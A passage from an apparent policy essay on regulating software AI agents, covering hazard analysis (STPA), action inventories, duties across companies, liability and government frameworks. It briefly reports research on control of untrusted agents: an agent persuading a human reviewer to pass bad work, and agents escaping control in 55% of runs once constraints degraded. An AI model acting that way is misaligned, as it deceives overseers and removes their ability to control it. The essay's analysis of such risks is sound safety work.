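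The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. However badly it misjudges a patient, it can't prescribe an opioid or isotretinoin capsules, which treat acne but can cause severe birth defects. Like a hard block, the list limits the damage from a mistake without anyone having to predict the mistake.

Physicians' supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Physicians then review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and check only a weekly sample from then on.

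These numbers provide useful but limited evidence. If an AI treats n patients without a serious error, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n. A perfect record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and over 500 patients with up to 0.6%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 500 patients would be

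0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

or about 61%. That may be acceptable for skin creams, where most mistakes cause irritation or delay. It would be far too little for insulin, where one wrong dose can kill.

Utah can change its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't change federal device law. A system that prescribes directly to patients wouldn't qualify for the FDA's exemption for software that advises professionals, so it might still need the agency's approval even with the state's permission.

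### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The trading rules depend on orders reaching a limited number of exchanges through brokers, so the law can require brokers to check the orders. The purchasing agent's payments pass through a bank, which could do similar checks. But the agent's messages to staff and its commands to other companies' software don't pass through any single institution. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, sent commands to the hosting company without going through a broker.

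Brokers and doctors also need a licence, and regulators can fine them or stop them from working. That gives them a strong reason to keep controls running even when nothing has gone wrong for years, although it wasn't strong enough at Knight. The warehouse needs no licence to use a purchasing agent, and the supplier needs none to sell one. A licence also implies some knowledge of the work. A physician can tell whether a cream suits a patient, but the warehouse may have nobody who can judge everything its agent does.

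Measurable limits are easier to find for some of the agent's tasks than for others. An order for film has a price and a quantity, as a share order does, so most of the trading controls would suit the agent's purchases. But no maximum value would have stopped the message to the night shift. The medical grid could be applied to that message, since workers rely heavily on such instructions and an arm can injure them badly. But a grade only determines how much care the developer must take, and doesn't block a particular message.

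A general-purpose agent also has trouble building the kind of record Utah uses. The 500 reviewed prescriptions are evidence about the next patient because that patient also has acne and the AI chooses from the same list. The purchasing agent's first 500 tasks might include 450 film orders, 49 invoices and one message about where to stack the surplus. A perfect record on the orders is very little evidence that the agent will handle the message correctly. The warehouse could count each type of task separately and loosen supervision only for those with a long enough record, but some types would be so rare that they never reached 100, and after every change of model the old record might no longer apply.

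## How could hazards and duties be defined for software agents?

Trading rules count lost money as harm, and medical rules cover dangerous advice, but each set applies to only one field. The warehouse's purchasing agent can buy film, pay an invoice and direct the night shift within an hour. A safety rule for such an agent needs a definition of hazard that doesn't depend on the agent having a body or doing one kind of work. The rule also has to specify which companies must act on the hazard.

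### Adding harms to the list

The smallest change would keep ISO's chain from hazard to injury and lengthen the list of hazards. Obi and colleagues did this for SafeGate, their system for screening commands to robots. They adapted ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 into four types of hazard:

- physical, which could injure someone or damage an object;
- psychological, such as fear, invasion of privacy or loss of dignity;
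- operational, where a task exceeds what the robot can safely do;
- consequential, where the action looks safe but its outcome isn't, as when a robot leaves a box where someone will trip over it.

The consequential type is the most useful for software. The agent's message to the night shift was only text, and the danger came from what people did after reading it. This type also includes effects on third parties who haven't consented, which might cover the flower importer whose dock slot the agent cancelled.

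The list still doesn't cover the unwanted film, because a hazardous situation in this scheme requires an exposed person. A list written for software agents has much the same gap. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from the Singapore government's technology agency, lists nine kinds of hazard, including data breaches, service failures, fraud and physical harm to users. None clearly covers an honest but expensive mistake, even though the framework includes buying and paying among the things agents can do.

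Legislators could easily draft a fifth type, "financial loss", but a list of harms gives an engineer little help in finding out how an agent might cause them. The four types also mix harms ("psychological") with causes ("consequential"), so two assessors could easily file the same event under different headings.

### Starting from losses and commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with what people don't want to lose. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence, where accidents often happen because parts that work as designed interact badly. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

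1. List the losses, meaning any harm, damage or cost that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The "controller" giving a command can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For every command, consider whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it wrongly, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
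4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe commands.

In ISO 12100, a hazard is a source of harm, such as a moving arm. In STPA, it is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The STPA definition covers a state such as "the warehouse has ordered more film than it can use", even though it involves no moving part and nobody is nearby. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the warehouse must not order more film than it can use.

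Mylius tried STPA on a published plan for supervising an untrusted AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analysis found possible causes of failure in the technology, the staff and the organisation. For example, the agent might persuade a human reviewer to pass bad work, or managers might delay a shutdown because a project was urgent. Mylius concludes that the method can find causes that unstructured methods may miss.

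That result is modest, because the plan was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius didn't test a rival method on the same problem. The best practical evidence in the paper comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two other methods to a typical AI company, using public documents. They used STPA to show how a correct order to stop an agent can arrive too late because the warning sits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide. They also accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. This makes STPA awkward as a legal test, since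 a court couldn't compare a company's analysis with one right answer. An inspector could still check whether the company had considered every command, and assessing a machine's risks requires judgement too.

### The purchasing agent, step by step

The warehouse could begin with four losses: an injury to anyone (L1), the loss of more money than it has agreed to risk (L2), damage to an outsider's money, data, property or bookings (L3), and a halt in packing (L4). Without L4, an agent that never bought anything would look perfectly safe. These losses suggest four hazards:

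- H1: a worker has instructions to enter a place that isn't safe at that moment (L1);
- H2: the warehouse has committed money to goods it can't use, or to the wrong payee (L2);
- H3: the agent has changed a booking or record that belongs to someone else (L3);
- H4: film will run out before the next delivery (L4).

The control structure includes people and other companies as well as the agent.

| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
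|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the budget, set permissions, approve orders, pause the agent | Bank statements, the agent's reports |
| Purchasing agent | Order, cancel, pay, book the dock, message staff | Stock records, prices, invoices, confirmations |
| Suppliers | Accept an order, deliver, send an invoice | The order and the payment |
| Night shift | Move pallets | The agent's messages, and what they can see |
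| Maintenance team | Open and close the fence around the robot arm | Repair requests |

The table shows two faults. The agent tells people where to go but gets no information about the fence, and the night shift has no way to tell the agent that an instruction looks dangerous.

The table contains 15 commands, so the third stage involves 60 questions, most of which take a minute or two. Here is one unsafe command of each type:

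| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A spending limit blocks a film order, nobody notices, and the agent places no other | H4 | Every blocked order must reach a named buyer in time to order by hand |
| Wrongly given | The agent orders 40 cartons of six rolls when the warehouse needs 40 rolls | H2 | Code outside the agent must convert each order to rolls and reject more than six weeks' use |
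| Wrong time | At 18:00 the agent assigns the aisle beside the arm, at 20:00 the fence opens for repairs, and at 22:00 the shift reads the message | H1 | The task system must check the location again when a worker accepts the job |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a weekly standing order running after the busy season | H2 | Standing orders must expire after four weeks unless a person renews them |

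The 18:00 message was correct when the agent wrote it, the maintenance team followed its procedure, and the arm worked normally, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that many of the hazards found for a robot that holds patients in position came from bad timing or a misread situation, not from failed components.

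The fourth stage is to find the reason for each unsafe command. The agent's information about the warehouse covered free floor space but not repairs. A more capable language model would make the same mistake unless someone gave it the repair schedule.

Someone also has to turn the constraints into rules that ordinary software can enforce. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show how to do this with a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. In their example, the user adds a medical appointment, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells colleagues the reason. They list what each person values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the other guests, and treat a violation of any of these values as a loss. From these losses they derive the rules that the agent must not put private details in an email and must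 email every guest after each change.

Their four kinds of rules all suit the purchasing agent. The software could block any order for more than six weeks' supply, require an alert after each blocked order, allow small repeat orders, and ask a person to renew a standing order.

Doshi and colleagues then checked a mathematical model of such a system, using a program that searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still do its job under the rules. But the guarantee depends on correct labels. If nobody marks an appointment as private, or records that the fence is open, the rule won't apply. Doshi and colleagues also deliberately chose an agent with a single task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. The warehouse might therefore do better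 with one agent that buys and another that directs staff.

Lawyers may object that if any unwelcome outcome can count as a loss, safety law will have no boundary and inspectors will be reviewing bad bargains. This is a good reason not to copy STPA's definition into a statute unchanged. Legislators could instead make hazard analysis compulsory for some losses and leave the rest to the company. The warehouse can manage its own money and packing line through contracts and spending limits. The law could require the warehouse to consider injuries to anyone and direct interference with an outsider's money, data, property or bookings. The word "direct" would exclude a rival supplier that lost a sale because the agent found cheaper film. Households might need protection for their own losses too, since few would carry out a hazard analysis.

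### Listing what the agent can do

Many small companies will never draw a control structure, but they could list their agent's actions in an afternoon. Nannini and colleagues use an agent's external actions to find the relevant laws, and those actions are also a good start for a safety inventory.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do. An agent that follows a strict script but can empty a bank account may be more dangerous than one that plans freely but can spend at most €500.

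*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a register that marks each action as reversible, irreversible or compensable, such as an order that the supplier will take back for a fee. Under this scheme, a doubt that calls only for monitoring when an action is reversible can require a person's decision when it isn't. The paper also distinguishes access from authority. A junior underwriter may be able to use a payout system without having the authority to approve a particular payout, and an agent with a valid credential may likewise lack the authority for a particular action.

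For the purchasing agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Action | Whom it affects | Can anyone undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Nobody | Yes | None |
| Order from an approved supplier | The warehouse and the supplier | At a cost, if the supplier accepts returns | Spending cap |
| Cancel a dock slot | Other users of the dock | Only while the slot is still free | Its own slots only |
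| Pay a new account | The warehouse | Rarely | A person approves |
| Tell staff where to stack film | Workers in the area | Not once they have acted | Location check |
| Pass a password to another program | Anyone that program can reach | Only in part | Forbidden |

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions and gives sending communications as an example. If this were applied literally, a manager would have to approve every email to a supplier, which could cause the alert fatigue that IMDA itself warns about. It makes more sense to decide whether a message needs approval by considering what the reader is likely to do next.

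IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation and replaced its IT request system with its own agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
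| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos says the change saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the scheme is safe.

An inventory also considers each action separately, so it can miss the danger of combining two permissions, such as reading stock levels and messaging staff. A company could therefore inventory every action and use STPA only for those that could injure someone or can't be reversed.

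A fair criticism of such lists is that they go stale. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this happens without any misconduct. Exceptions to the permissions pile up, staff remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and reviewers face more work in the same hours. All these changes weaken the controls. A new model can also make the old settings wrong immediately.

Hazards and duties could be defined partly by listing what agents can do instead of the products they use. Khoo and colleagues point out that four different search tools give an agent the same ability, and that separate rules for each tool would soon be obsolete. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that engineers in older industries keep a system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, up to date until the system goes out of service. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring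 decay, for example by reporting how many exceptions there are, how old they are and how long staff take to respond to an alert.

Ideally, the warehouse could generate the list from the system that issues the agent's credentials. An action missing from the list would then fail, so someone would have to update the list to get the work done. A list that the agent merely reads is much less reliable. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which agents never escaped control while their constraints were intact, but did so in 55% of runs when the constraints had degraded and an unsafe action was available. Pressure to reach a goal made this worse, but had a smaller effect. Violations also increased sharply when a shortened version of the agent's working history left out the constraints.

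### Who can prevent, stop, reverse and pay?

Redefining a hazard for software agents has little legal effect until somebody has a duty to deal with it. Machinery law gives most duties to the manufacturer, which designs the whole machine before selling it. No single company has that kind of control over a software agent, so it makes more sense to base duties on what each company is able to do.

| Company | Prevent | Detect | Stop | Reverse | Pay |
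|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and test the model with tools | Similar failures among many customers | Withdraw a model version | Rarely able to | For defects in the model |
| System provider, which builds the agent | Put limits in code outside the model | Record every action | Halt all copies | Build in a way to undo each step | For defects in the agent |
| Deployer | Grant few permissions and update the list | Compare orders with stock and bank records | Withdraw credentials | Cancel orders and return goods | First, to injured people and other outsiders |
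| API or platform operator | Refuse requests outside an agent's authority | Notice unusual volumes | Block a credential | Keep deleted data for a time | For its own failures |
| Payment firm | Apply limits and check payees | Flag odd payments | Freeze payments | Try to recall money | For payments the law treats as unauthorised |

The deletion at PocketOS shows why platforms belong in the table. It happened too quickly for any manager to react, and the model's developer knew nothing about the database. A hosting company can make such a mistake harmless by keeping deleted data for a week, no matter which agent sent the command or why.

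The message to the night shift is different because it never left the warehouse. Only the deployer knew about the repairs, so it should have the main duty to prevent the accident. The system provider could reasonably have a narrower duty to supply a setting that prevents instructions to store goods in closed areas.

Each duty also needs a named owner. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and found no one assigned to pause or restrict a system, or to report incidents. The frameworks named one role that could expand a system's use, but no equivalent role that could reduce it. The companies may have unpublished arrangements. In the warehouse, a manager who can raise the agent's budget should also be able to lower it.

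Stopping an agent can be gradual or partial. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, recommends closer monitoring first, then less autonomy, then isolation and finally shutdown. An agent that also runs the payroll could keep doing so after losing permission to order film.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places some controls in agreements between companies, such as contracts or platform terms. These could set standards of conduct for agents, name an arbitrator and allow time to cancel high-value deals. A cancellation period would have helped with the €60,000 of film, but not with the forged invoice.

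Compensation is easiest to arrange if the victim has only one company to pursue. If an importer's flowers wilt because the agent cancelled the importer's dock slot, the warehouse or its insurer could pay first. The insurer could then recover the money from the system provider if the log contained evidence that the agent had ignored who owned the slot. British rules for self-driving cars work similarly: an insurer compensates the victim promptly, then claims from whoever could best have prevented the harm.

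### Autonomy levels and existing liability law

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, would extend the British approach to software agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move towards developers. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and its developers bear more of the liability, possibly without fault.

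The principle is fair, since someone who can't control an agent shouldn't carry all the blame for it. But the levels are a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. A level 5 agent with a €500 limit can lose at most €500, while a level 2 agent might send a worker towards a running machine. Interface acknowledges that users who escape liability at level 5 would have less reason to choose a safer agent, and it wants neither side to be fully free of responsibility. It also points out that self-driving cars need official authorisation in Britain, and agents don't.

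Interface also presents the case against new legislation. Negligence law already applies to agents in principle, and courts can adapt the standard of reasonable care as they learn more. Payment law, workplace law and trading rules cover much of the rest. Legislators who act too early might write into law a distinction, such as the boundary between levels 3 and 4, that soon makes no sense.

This argument is strong for injuries, where courts have long experience. It is weaker for outsiders who lose only money, because many courts exclude such claims however careless the defendant was. Victims also need evidence, and Interface notes that people don't always know when they are dealing with an agent, which they would need to know to sue over it. Courts judging reasonable care look at industry practice, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an index of 30 agents in which 25 disclosed no results from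 internal safety tests.

A duty to keep records would therefore help existing law work, but the records must be more than the agent's own account of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company can support the claim "every external action is logged" only by checking its log against an independent record that no relevant action can bypass, and checking that record against the log. The bank's statement would be such a record for the purchasing agent's payments. No such record exists for spoken instructions that a supervisor passes on from the agent.

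### What governments have proposed

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, announced IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Users should not be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. Companies should agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for security and performance.

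The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court might treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

The American work focuses on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The planned project would test how a company can identify its agents, limit their authority, record on whose behalf they act and link each action to the responsible person. It would produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk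 by one of the concept paper's authors.

The project covers agents that a company runs inside its own systems. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, the kind that outsiders such as the film seller and the flower importer deal with, for possible later work. Two related drafts have similar limits, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. NIST's draft on AI documentation covers data and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it doesn't cover an agent's permissions or approval steps. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, leaves each user to decide what its agents may do.

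Academic proposals address strangers more directly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' identity checks on customers. Before dealing with an agent, a company would find out who stands behind it, what it can do, what it may spend, and who can pause it or settle a dispute. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that links each permission to a cryptographic key. If the warehouse's agent tried to order 100 pallets when its registered limit was 20, the sale would fail automatically, so the seller wouldn't have to guess whether the agent had authority.

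A registry works only if agents keep the same identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. A seller also can't use the registry to check whether a permitted order is sensible. An order for 20 pallets would pass even if the warehouse needed only two.

Registries and platform checks could also strengthen large companies. Suppose compliance costs an agent's supplier €200,000 a year. That is €2,000 per customer if the supplier has 100 customers, but €2 if it has 100,000. A platform that sells its own agent might also use safety as an excuse to reject rivals. Interface notes a similar worry that strict liability could deter smaller firms, though it finds little conclusive evidence so far.

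Legislators can reduce the problem by attaching duties to what an agent does. A small supplier's agent that only drafts orders would then need almost no checks, but any supplier's agent that pays new accounts would have to be checked. Legislators could also require platforms to publish their tests, accept every agent that passes and give reasons for a refusal. The fixed costs would still favour large suppliers to some extent, but some protections cost small suppliers nothing. For example, a hosting company that keeps deleted data for a week protects its customers against deletions by any agent, including the company's own.
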